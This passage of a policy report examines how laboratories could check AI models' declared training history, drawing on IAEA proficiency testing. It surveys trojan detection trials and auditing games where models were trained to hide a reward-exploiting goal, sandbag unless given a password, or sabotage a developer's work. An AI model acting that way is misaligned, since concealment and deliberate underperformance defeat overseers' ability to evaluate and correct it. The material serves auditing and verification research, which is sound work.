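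### The joint testing exercises

Government institutes have already tried testing the same AI models together, through a network that governments set up in 2024. It was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China and Russia, which both have laboratories in the IAEA's network, are not members.

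In the exercises, the institutes tested how models behave by giving them questions or tasks and judging the responses. They did not try to work out from the weights how the models were trained, so the results are evidence about how well institutes can work together, not about the accuracy of weight forensics.

The network began with a trial on one of Meta's Llama models in late 2024. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a second, larger exercise, which tested whether Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, two models with published weights, would refuse harmful requests in ten languages. The participating institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, and Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. A third AI model judged the responses, and then people from the institutes judged them again. The human reviewers found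 85 percent of one model's responses acceptable and 74 percent of the other's.

Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests, with the same settings but slightly different computing set-ups, to see how much this affected the results. This was the part of the exercise most like a split sample. Singapore repeated some of its own tests and considered the results "sufficiently consistent", but most of the analysis used a single run in each language.

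The AI judge disagreed with the human judges on more than 5 percent of responses in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 percent in Japanese. Its errors were systematic. In one set of 800 Japanese responses, 400 from each model, the human judges found 111 unacceptable. The AI judge accepted 59 of these, or 53 percent, and never rejected a response that the human judges had accepted. Across languages, it often accepted responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. If a second institute had used the same judge, it would probably have missed many of the same responses, and the two institutes' agreement would have been misleading.

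The human judgments were not fully independent either. According to the Japanese section of the report, the people judging the responses could see which model had written each one and what the AI judge had decided. IAEA laboratories, by contrast, receive coded samples and report separately. In the next exercise, Singapore kept the AI verdicts separate from the sheets where people recorded theirs.

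Taking part in an exercise also does not make an institute an independent check on the result. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines the role of Kenya, whose staff judged the Swahili responses and wrote the analysis of them but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. Singapore had built the tools and run the tests, so a mistake in the tools could have affected the Swahili results without the Kenyan staff being able to detect it.

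A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that can use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on its two parts. In the part led by Singapore, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks tested whether the agents would commit fraud or leak private information. Two AI models and human judges assessed the agents' behaviour. Depending on the language, one model disagreed with the human judges on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent.

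As in the football and brain studies, the human judges sometimes disagreed even when they had the same record of what an agent had done. They had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. Some judges almost always chose pass or fail, while others were more willing to record that neither applied. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing before the test begins on what counts as a pass for ambiguous tasks.

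In the other part, Britain, the European Union and Australia tested two models on 119 hacking exercises. They ran baseline tests to make their set-ups consistent, and then each institute varied different settings, such as how randomly the model chose its words. This divided the work efficiently but meant the institutes mostly did not repeat each other's measurements.

The results show why a single attempt would be a poor basis for comparing laboratories. Each model had ten attempts at each task. Of the 79 tasks in the easier set, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not others. If a model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, two laboratories trying once each will disagree half the time. Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and changed little after that.

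More attempts would not have corrected faults in the test itself. On 13 to 40 percent of the tasks the models failed, they encountered problems such as missing or incorrect files in the simulated computers. Seah and colleagues write that the tasks were still solvable but the faults may have made the models look less capable than they were. Every institute that used the same simulated computers could have underestimated the models in the same way.

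The report also contradicts itself about one of its main findings. Its detailed results show that more randomness reduced the success rate of the model it calls E and had little effect on model F, but its summary of key findings swaps the two models. A reader could find this mistake by comparing the summary with the results, but rerunning the tests would not reveal it.

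## How could laboratories be tested with models whose history is known?

An examiner could test an AI forensic laboratory with a reference model, one whose training history the examiner knows and the laboratory does not. The examiner would have to train the model or watch someone else do it, and record the starting weights, the training text, the number of tokens and the hours each chip ran.

A reference model also needs a declaration for the laboratory to check. The table gives some possible combinations.

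| Declared history | Actual history | Correct finding |
|---|---|---|
| New model, 2 trillion tokens | As declared | Consistent |
| Published model, lightly retrained | As declared | Consistent |
| Published model, lightly retrained | New model | Unrelated to the published model |
| New model | Published model, trained much further | Derived from the published model |
| New model, 2 trillion tokens | New model, 10 trillion tokens | Compute understated |

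The honestly declared models are the blanks, which show how often a laboratory falsely accuses a developer. The examiner can use the same file as a blank or a positive by changing the declaration. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens is a blank if the declaration gives that figure and a positive if it gives 2 trillion. The examiner would have to send the two versions to different laboratories, because a laboratory that received both could tell from the matching hashes that the files were identical.

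Nobody seems to have run a blind test of this kind on training history. In the most similar trials, organisers hid a fault or a goal in a model and asked people or programs to find it.

### Trials with planted faults

The largest trial was TrojAI, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. Its contractors wrote programs to detect trojans, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase or a patch on an image. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test team produced 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The team had about 28,000 more that were either surplus or not good enough to use.

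Contractors received some models, with the answers, for developing their programs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept the test models and ran the contractors' programs on computers cut off from the internet, so nobody outside NIST could inspect a test model. A team could submit a program about every 12 hours, which might have let it work out the answers by trial and error. The testers checked for this with a second set of hidden models. In the round they examined, programs did no better on the test set than on this second set, though they often did better on the models the contractors had been given. An examiner may therefore be able to reuse reference models if it reveals only the scores.

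TrojAI also shows that controls can mislead when they are too easy. In one round on language models, four teams' programs perfectly separated the models with trojans from the clean ones in a test set of 12. Every trojan in that round worked more than 95 percent of the time. When the testers tried the same programs on models with less reliable trojans, the worst result was close to guessing. Similarly, a laboratory that notices when a developer understates compute by a factor of 50 may not notice when the factor is three.

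The models' training history affected the results, even though the contractors did not have to determine it. Training language models from scratch cost too much, so the testers fine-tuned existing ones. Reese and colleagues write that this makes trojans much easier to find, because a program can compare each model with its clean parent. If a network made all its reference models from one parent, its laboratories could use the same comparison as a shortcut.

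A smaller trial from November 2026 is a better template for the procedure. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight small models to predict death or disability after a stroke, then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. They gave all 32 models random identifiers and fixed the answer key and judging rules before the first test. The AI model GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, using only that model's predictions.

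GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts, but it also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of its reports, and 60 percent of those failed the check. Most of the failures described something real but too small to count, while 15 percent of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. A simple script written by people who knew what kinds of flaw to look for found all 24 planted flaws.

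### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden property into a model and another team tries to discover it. For a game in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later made a public copy, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). They trained it on documents describing 52 supposed flaws, rewarded it for exploiting them, and then trained it to conceal this goal. One supposed flaw was that reward models give higher scores to answers that recommend films, so the model added film recommendations to its answers.

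*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the goal. But the game used only one model, which had a hidden goal, so it couldn't show how often the teams would have reported a hidden goal in a model without one. The teams also couldn't play again once they knew the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead gave the model to AI agents, which can start each attempt without knowledge of earlier ones. An agent found the goal in 13 percent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. One of the most useful tools was a search of the training data, which a laboratory with only the weights could not use.

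The UK AI Security Institute ran a game in which auditors tried to tell honest models from models that sandbag, meaning they do worse on a test than they can. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a kind of password. The other three were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that after 160 hours of work the auditors had classed one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they got two right.

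The auditors' mistake about the model Yew is especially relevant to weight forensics. They estimated a 95 percent chance that it was sandbagging, but it was a copy of a small published model, Llama 3.1 8B, padded with layers that did nothing. They had the original as a trusted comparison, and comparing the weights would probably have revealed the match at once. But the rules forbade them to work out which models the red team had started from, which is the one question about training history that laboratories can already answer well.

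Auditors did better on an easier test in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to avoid detection, and mixed them with two benign versions. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. Tossing a coin for each model would give that result one time in 32. The automated auditor alone exposed only one saboteur because it averaged its scores over many conversations, which hid the incriminating ones. The researcher caught the other two by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

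The method organisers use to plant a property in a model can affect the results as much as the auditor's skill. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, training each behaviour into models in four different ways. Averaged over the tools they tested, an AI agent's success rate at identifying the behaviour was 51 percent for the training method that was easiest to audit and 22 percent for the hardest. If organisers train every reference model by the same method, the test will measure only how well a laboratory handles models trained that way.

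### Honest models

All 56 of those models had a hidden behaviour, and the agent could name ten candidate behaviours for each, so the benchmark does not measure false accusations. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports a test with a blank, in which an AI auditor read conversations with an ordinary Llama model that had no hidden quirk. The auditor correctly concluded that the model had no quirk in 8, 49 or 53 percent of attempts, depending on the instructions the model had received. The rate was 8 percent when the instructions forbade the model to deny having a goal, and the auditor then typically described an invented goal of keeping users engaged. An examiner who sent this auditor only models with quirks would not have discovered these false accusations.

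A laboratory has to examine many blanks before its record means much. If it wrongly accuses a share p of honest developers, the chance that it clears n honest models without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a perfect record, at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works when n is large. To show that its false-positive rate is below 1 percent, a laboratory would have to clear about 300 honest models without a mistake. If it made one mistake, it would need to test about 470.

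The next table shows the exact formula applied to the trials, assuming that half of the TrojAI test models were clean, as in the programme as a whole.

| Trial | Clean models | Highest false-positive rate compatible with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | 2 | 78% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 3 | 63% |
| TrojAI, language models, April 2024 | about 6 | 39% |
| Liu and Yang | 8 | 31% |
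| TrojAI, language models, October 2024 | about 68 | 4% |

The auditor in Anthropic's 2026 game made no false accusations, but the game included only two benign models, so this is weak evidence that false accusations are rare. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few for any statistical guarantee.

### The cost of 300 models

For the NUSIMEP-8 test, staff filled 70 ampoules from one batch of solution. An examiner can similarly send copies of one reference model to every laboratory, but even with 300 copies, the examiner could test each laboratory only once. Each further test would need an independent reference model, produced by its own training run.

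The cost depends heavily on size. The table's estimates are based on a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and costs $2 an hour, and they exclude the cost of staff and failed runs.

| Reference model | Operations | Cost of one | Cost of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | $170 | $50,000 |
| 8 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | $1 million | $300 million |
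| Frontier-scale model | 2 × 10²⁵ | $28 million | $8.3 billion |

An examiner could save money by reusing models or training runs, but the tests would then provide less evidence than they appear to. For derivation tests, 25 independently trained models make 300 unrelated pairs, but only 12 of those pairs can be chosen without using a model twice, and a single odd model could cause 24 false matches. For compute estimates, the examiner could save copies of a model at several points in one training run, each with a different and exactly known amount of compute. But a peculiarity of that run would affect all the copies. Developers also usually make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of training, so a copy saved halfway may not resemble a finished model.

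The network could also test methods and laboratories separately. If several laboratories use the same program, the examiner needs to measure its false-positive rate only once, by running it on 300 honest models. Each laboratory would then need only occasional blind controls to check that its staff use the program properly and report the result truthfully.

### Can small models stand in for frontier models?

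Small models can reasonably replace large ones as blanks in derivation tests. The p-value in Zhu and colleagues' renumbering test is valid for models of any size, so a pair of small, unrelated models can show whether a laboratory carries out the test correctly. Small models are less useful for measuring how often a laboratory misses a real relationship, because a frontier developer may train a model much further than the examiner can afford to.

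In the TrojAI programme, whose largest models had 9 billion weights, Reese and colleagues found that methods based on analysing weights did best on small models and got worse as models grew. A laboratory's score on small reference models would therefore probably overstate its ability to examine large ones.

Compute estimates are the hardest case. The frontier-scale model in the table took about 170,000 times as many operations as the smallest one. Suppose a laboratory's method is exact for the smallest model, but its estimate rises only about eightfold (10^0.9) for each tenfold rise in true compute. Its estimate for the frontier-scale model would be too low by a factor of more than three. Testing the method only on small models of similar size would not reveal this error.

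An examiner could train hundreds of small models and a few dozen medium ones, then ask developers to let an observer record two or three frontier training runs. If a laboratory's errors grew with model size, the trend should appear in its results on the small and medium models, and its results on the frontier models would show whether the trend continued. Two or three frontier models could be enough to reveal a large bias, but they would be too few to establish a false-positive rate.

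### Scoring an estimate of compute

The examiner could grade compute estimates with the z-scores and zeta-scores that nuclear laboratories receive. Applying these to the logarithm of the estimate makes sense, because an error by a factor of two is about as serious at 10²³ operations as at 10²⁵.

Suppose the true compute is 10^25.3 operations and a laboratory reports 10^25.7, with a standard uncertainty of 0.2 in the exponent. The examiner allows a standard deviation of 0.3. The reference value has its own uncertainty of 0.05, or about 12 percent, because chip records don't show exactly how many operations went into the training. The scores are

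z = (25.7 − 25.3) / 0.3 ≈ 1.3

zeta = (25.7 − 25.3) / √(0.2² + 0.05²) ≈ 1.9

Both are satisfactory because they are below 2, even though the estimate is two and a half times too high. If the legal limit were 10^25.5, the laboratory's estimate would be over the limit even though the developer had obeyed it. If the inspectorate used the one-in-20 safety margin described earlier, it would act only on estimates above about 10^25.8, so it would not act against this developer.

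Satisfactory scores can also hide a bias. If the laboratory's results were too high by 0.4 on each of ten reference models, it would pass every time. Random errors of 0.2 should largely cancel out over ten models, leaving an average error of about 0.06. An average of 0.4 would show a fault in the method, so the examiner should look at a laboratory's scores together as well as one by one.

### Scoring accusations and probabilities

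For yes-or-no findings, the examiner should count false positives and misses separately. In a test with 300 truthfully declared models and 30 falsely declared ones, a laboratory that approved everything would be right 91 percent of the time while missing every false declaration. The examiner should also count abstentions, because otherwise a laboratory could get a perfect score by answering only the easiest cases.

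A laboratory might instead state the probability that a declaration is false. The Brier score can measure how accurate these probabilities are. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the correct answer, which is 1 if the declaration is false and 0 if it is true. Lower scores are better, and a laboratory that always states 50 percent scores 0.25.

The sandbagging game provides real probabilities to score. The table shows how likely the auditors thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

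| Model | Truth | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.63** | **0.45** |

By this measure, the auditors would have done better both times by saying 50 percent for every model. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their probabilities. The rules gave the auditors a reason to do so, because a sandbagging model counted as caught only if they put the probability at 90 percent or more. The Brier score removes that incentive, since a laboratory gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes.

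TrojAI first used a harsher measure, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. If a program assigns a 90 percent probability that a clean model has a trojan, its penalty is 2.3. At 99.9 percent the penalty is 6.9, and at 100 percent it is infinite. Contractors learned to avoid extreme answers and spent much time adjusting their probabilities. TrojAI then switched to AUC, which measures only how well a program ranks models with trojans above clean ones.

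AUC is useful for comparing detection methods, but an inspectorate would need other measures too. A laboratory that gave every false declaration a 51 percent probability of being false, and every honest one 50 percent, would have a perfect AUC. An inspector who received one of its reports and didn't know how it assigned probabilities would see little reason to investigate.

### Can a model be coded?

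A code number hides much less about a model than about a swipe. The model's architecture and vocabulary may point to one developer. Converting a published model to another format would stop the laboratory from identifying it by its hash, but a derivation test would still match it to the published version. The laboratory needs such tests to do its job, so the examiner can't stop it from recognising published models and their close descendants.

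Renumbering a model's hidden units would not disguise it well either. The renumbering would destroy the evidence that Zhu and colleagues' test relies on, but Zhang and Goldstein's test could still identify the model.

An unpublished model is harder to identify, since a laboratory may have nothing to compare it with. The model's answers might still reveal its origin, for example by naming its developer. A government laboratory might also recognize a model from its own country if it had examined that model before.

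A published model can't serve as a reference for testing a laboratory's compute estimates if the laboratory can recognise it and copy the developer's figure. A newly trained model avoids this problem, but if it is much smaller or cruder than the real samples, the laboratory will know it is a control.

Small mistakes can also reveal a control. Before their first test, Liu and Yang found that their software's error messages would have shown the auditor the layer that added the planted flaw. They removed this information and later checked the auditor's requests for attempts to look inside the software. A model's settings file, file names and dates could also reveal a control.

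### Limiting what a laboratory can do with the identity

The examiner could keep the model and give laboratories only computed statistics. NIST did something similar in TrojAI by running the contractors' programs itself. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial of double-blind evaluations in cryptographically secure environments. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the trial as a way to build trust in benchmarks for proprietary models, not as a test of training history.

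With this arrangement, the laboratory's program has access to the model even though its staff never see it. A dishonest laboratory could write a program that recognises its own country's model and reports no relation to any other. Someone would therefore have to inspect the code, which is easier for a short statistical test than for a large AI auditor. All the laboratories would also depend on the examiner's computers, so a fault there could affect every result. Agreeing on a few statistics in advance would be safer still, but it would prevent a laboratory from following up anything unexpected.

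Decoys would let laboratories keep the files. Suppose a real sample appears to be a fine-tuned version of a published model. The examiner could fine-tune four more models from the same parent, give all five similar declarations and send them together. A laboratory that wanted to protect the real sample might recognise the family but not know which model it was. If it falsified one result at random, it would pick a decoy 80 percent of the time, and the examiner would know the right answer. Fine-tuning takes fairly little compute, so this could work well for models with published parents. It would be much harder for a secret frontier model, because the examiner would need an equally large model to make convincing decoys.

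Committing to an analysis plan in advance, as suggested earlier, would help even if the laboratory recognised the model. The plan would name the program, the comparison models and the threshold for a finding. The laboratory could give the examiner a hash of the plan, so that the examiner could later confirm that nobody had changed it.

A plan needs some room for changes. Liu and Yang committed their plan before training any models, then amended seven points before the first test. Afterwards they disclosed two departures from it and labelled the analyses they had added once they knew the results. In Anthropic's 2026 game, investigators whose plan allowed only the automated auditor's average scores would have missed two of the three saboteurs. A laboratory should be free to investigate further, provided it also reports the planned result and says which findings came from analyses it chose after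 seeing the model.

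## Who could run an AI laboratory network, and who would hold the weights?

Reference models can show whether laboratories are ready for real samples, but someone still has to obtain those samples. The IAEA can do this because states have signed agreements that let its inspectors in. It also has staff who code the samples, its own laboratory and a Board of Governors, drawn from member states, that receives its findings. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification for 2026, or 39 percent of the IAEA's regular operating budget. As of December 2026, no international organisation has comparable powers or resources for examining AI models.

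### The right to take a sample

A safeguards agreement gives the IAEA the duty and the authority to check a state's nuclear material. The IAEA reports that 144 states also had an additional protocol in force by mid-2025. This second agreement lets inspectors visit more places, including buildings where the state has declared no nuclear material, and take swipe samples there.

A legal right to inspect does not guarantee access. The IAEA stopped all its inspections on the ground in Iran in February 2026, its Director General told the Board in June (IAEA, 2026). According to a Board resolution (IAEA, 2026), the agency had been unable to check Iran's declared enriched uranium for nearly a year. Laboratories can't help if they receive no swipe samples. But because Iran has a safeguards agreement, the Board can treat the lack of access as a question of compliance. An AI company that refused to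 give its weights to a foreign laboratory would break no international rule.

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, though neither side explained how this would work. Neither agreement, as reported, lets one country examine the other's models.

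A treaty would also need national laws to back it. The IAEA's agreements bind states, which then require nuclear plant operators to cooperate. Private companies own most of the leading AI models, so each government would have to require its developers to declare large training runs and submit weights. The treaty would have to define a training run, or a developer could avoid declaring a large one by splitting it into several smaller ones.

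### Candidate hosts

| Possible host | Members | Access to closed weights | Current work | Does China take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Nine countries and the European Union | No power of its own | Joint tests, guidance for evaluators | No |
| New treaty body | None yet | Whatever the treaty grants | None | Depends on the treaty |
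| Accreditation system | National accreditation bodies | None | Checks laboratories and test providers in many fields | Yes |
| Private evaluators | Companies and non-profits | By agreement with the developer | Tests of how models behave | No joint scheme to join |

The institutes in the international network already test models together. According to the UK government, Britain became the network's coordinator when the network took its present name. In 2026 the members completed their first guidance document, which advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable and keeping logs. The AI Security Institute describes the guidance as covering what models can do, not how developers trained them.

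Members depend on developers for access to closed models. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the blogger tomsmilton writes that Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. If so, the network's eight other non-American members could not have checked the British results on Mythos.

Members also have national aims. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, writes that its AI centre will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. China has a separate counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Admitting it would make the network's results more credible in Beijing, but would probably make American developers less willing to share weights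 with the network.

A treaty body could have stronger powers. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) suggests an International AI Agency that would certify national regulation. States without certified rules could not import advanced chips, which would give most countries a strong reason to join. The incentive would be weaker for China, which makes AI chips of its own. Belfield suggests the agency could grow out of the institutes' network and the international AI summits, but calls inspections a long-term goal. The IAEA's model agreement on inspections came 13 years after its founding.

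China would have a larger role in the agreement proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and ban some research, which would give laboratories a clear rule to test models against. But the two governments have so far agreed only to talk, not to limit their own developers.

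### Accreditation and private evaluators

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. To be accredited, a laboratory must show an outside body that its staff are competent, its methods valid and its work impartial. The OPCW and WADA both require this accreditation. ISO/IEC 17043 sets similar requirements for organisations that run proficiency tests. For example, they must take steps to prevent collusion and check that participants receive equivalent samples. China's national accreditation service uses both standards and belongs to the international system in which such bodies recognise one another's accreditations.

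Accreditation covers specific methods rather than everything a laboratory does. An AI laboratory could plausibly seek it for a derivation test, because it can document the test's error rates. It would struggle to do so for estimates of training compute, because nobody has a validated method. An organisation that supplied reference models would have to prove that the training histories it used as the correct answers were accurate.

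This route could start without a treaty, but it would not give a laboratory access to anyone's weights. It also would not guarantee accurate work, since some accredited laboratories missed the IAEA's goals in NUSIMEP-8.

Private evaluators, such as Apollo Research in London, already test models for developers. They can hire specialists quickly, and an inspectorate could pay two evaluators to examine the same model separately. But the developer currently usually decides who gets access and on what terms, so one with something to hide could refuse. China also has evaluators, but an American company would have little reason to give them access voluntarily.

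### What the published proposals say

Most published plans for verifying AI agreements focus on chips and data centres. In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that chips, being physical objects, are easier to control than data or algorithms. They think governments could verify rules for AI data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

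*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), another MIRI report, describes how inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Each data centre would keep a record of what its chips had done, and a verifier could check it by rerunning part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trusted. For example, if a developer had saved its model at two points during training, the verifier could repeat the training from the earlier copy and see whether it produced the later one. This would be much better evidence of the compute used than finished weights, but the verifier would need the training data and software as well as the weights.

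Scher and Thiergart also discuss how one country could test another's model without receiving a copy. The test would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. This environment could also confirm that the weights were the ones the developer used, which a hash can't do. But they warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

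Several other proposals borrow from the IAEA more directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its framework partly on the agency's practice of checking that declarations are both correct and complete. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the agency's tools with possible AI versions. Krawec rates a public database of news and company announcements as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She rates compulsory lists of data-centre hardware as much less feasible, because no central body exists to demand them.

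A brief by the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board includes how a system was trained among the properties that verification should cover, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*. The newest proposal is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in November 2026 by Shih, Song and colleagues, a team of Chinese and Western researchers. They discuss verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

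None of these proposals seems to include a network in which several laboratories examine the same weights and report separately. The nearest ideas are in the Oxford report, where Harack and colleagues mention that three separately designed devices, supplied by the inspected side, the inspecting side and a third party, could record the same data traffic and raise an alarm if their records differed. This resembles a split sample, but it would check whether the records were accurate, not whether experts had interpreted a model correctly. They also suggest building secure facilities in several countries, so that no host could gain leverage by threatening to close the only one.

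### A copy of the weights is the product

A swipe sample can reveal what a plant has processed, but a thief could not use it to build the plant. A thief with a copy of a model's weights can run the model, sell it or retrain it to remove its safeguards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which produced the Oxford report, similarly writes that a verification scheme might be reasonable for aggregate traffic data but impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula.

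Weights can also be stolen quickly. Sending the 140-gigabyte file of a model with 70 billion weights would take about 19 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The owner would still have the original and might not notice the theft.

Suppose each laboratory that stores a model has a 2 percent chance per year of losing it to a thief, independently of the others. If n laboratories hold copies, the chance that at least one loses it is

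P = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

The chance is 4 percent a year for two laboratories and 18 percent for ten. If the ten deleted their copies after a month, it would fall to about 1.7 percent. But nobody can verify that a laboratory has deleted every copy, and a laboratory that served its own government might keep one.

A developer may be least willing to give its weights to the laboratory that would be most useful for checking a result. A finding about an American model would be more convincing if American and Chinese laboratories agreed on it, but China would gain a great deal from a copy of the weights. In the IAEA's network, a Russian laboratory can examine dust from an American ally without receiving anything of comparable value.

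Companies have resisted inspections for this reason before. Belfield recounts that in the 1990s the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. The United States rejected the draft inspection protocol in 2001.

### Open models and closed models

Laboratories face no custody problem with open-weight models, because anyone can download them without permission and examine them by any method.

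A network limited to these models would miss the cases that matter most, because a developer that wanted to hide a large training run would be unlikely to publish the model's weights. It would also treat developers unequally, since it could examine models from Alibaba and Huawei but not from Anthropic, which keeps its weights closed. China might reasonably object to an inspection system that left out some of the leading American models.

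For closed models, teams from different laboratories could visit the developer one after another. The laboratory that the IAEA jointly operates in Rokkasho, Japan, for nuclear material samples collected at the site is a partial precedent. The weights would stay with the developer, so the visits would add little risk of theft. But if the developer supplied the computers, it could alter them to give every team the same false result. Visitors could reduce this risk by bringing their own computer and leaving it behind to be destroyed. A small machine might be enough for a derivation test, since Zeng and colleagues' method needs only one graphics card.

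The developer could instead place a copy of the weights in a secure facility shared by several countries. Harack and colleagues describe a neutral data centre, preferably in a country not strongly aligned with either side. Normally, nothing would enter or leave unless both the inspected and inspecting sides agreed, and each might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the memory. Laboratories could send their own programs to run there, keeping their different methods while sharing one copy. They would also share computers, though a second facility would allow a check on the first. At the 2 percent risk assumed above, two facilities would have a 4 percent chance of a theft each year, however many laboratories used them.

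The facility would also have to limit what laboratories could take out. A thief would need 140,000 one-megabyte reports to carry off a 140-gigabyte model, but a single report could hold about 500 pages of text, enough to describe the developer's most valuable training methods. Ten four-digit scores contain about 133 bits, about as much as 17 typed characters. Harack and colleagues warn that someone could hide data even in the last digits of a number, so the facility should round the scores.

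Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors could examine the secret material themselves and then live apart from most of society for a time, but only in rare, high-stakes disputes that nobody can settle another way. An assessor could notice something that no agreed test measured, but few experts would be likely to volunteer.

Each side would also want to inspect the other's programs before they ran. A developer that saw how a forensic test worked might learn how to defeat it. Harack and colleagues say confidential computing could hide parts of a program while letting the other side test them, but this would add another system that both sides would have to trust.

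| Arrangement | How several laboratories take part | Main threat to independence | Added risk of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Each downloads a copy | Shared methods | None |
| Developer's premises | Teams visit in turn | Developer controls the computers | Low |
| Shared secure facility | Each sends a program or staff | Shared computers | Rises with each facility |
| Copies sent out | Each receives the whole file | Shared methods | Rises with each laboratory |

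Laboratories may not need the whole model. Zhang and Goldstein's derivation test can work with just the vocabulary table. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, the table has about 128,000 rows of 8,192 numbers, or 1.5 percent of the weights. A secure facility could check the full model, extract the table and send copies to ten laboratories, and nobody could run the model from the copies. The table would still reveal some design details, and it would not help much with estimating compute. All ten laboratories would also rely on the same part of the file, so an unusual table could mislead them all.

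### Would anyone pay for it, and who would work there?

Governments are already reluctant to spend more on nuclear verification. The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is unchanged from 2025, even for inflation, and €159.4 million of planned operating work across the agency has no regular funding. Yet the number of samples submitted for analysis rose by about 11 percent between 2020–2021 and 2022–2023. An AI laboratory network would compete with these needs for money.

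Derivation tests would cost far less than secure facilities, specialist staff and large reference models. Harack and colleagues say that moving computing into fewer, larger neutral data centres would reduce the number of sites that need monitoring. That might save inspectors money, but only if states first agreed to put valuable chips outside their own territory. The blogger tomsmilton argues that Britain's spending on its AI institute has also helped the country's AI industry. If that is right, a government with little interest in an international laboratory might still pay for a national one.

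The people best able to examine frontier models often work for the companies that build them. Britain recruited some from American developers to work in government for a time, according to tomsmilton. Such recruits bring current knowledge, which a laboratory needs because training methods change quickly, but they may own shares in a former employer or hope to return to it. A network could bar them from cases involving that company, though this would leave even fewer people for each case.

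France's AI institute suggests that evaluators with limited resources begin with light tests and look more closely only if they find something. A network could screen open models automatically this way. Sharing one program among all its laboratories would also save experts' time, but the laboratories would then make the same errors.

### Can rivals inspect each other, and are the methods good enough?

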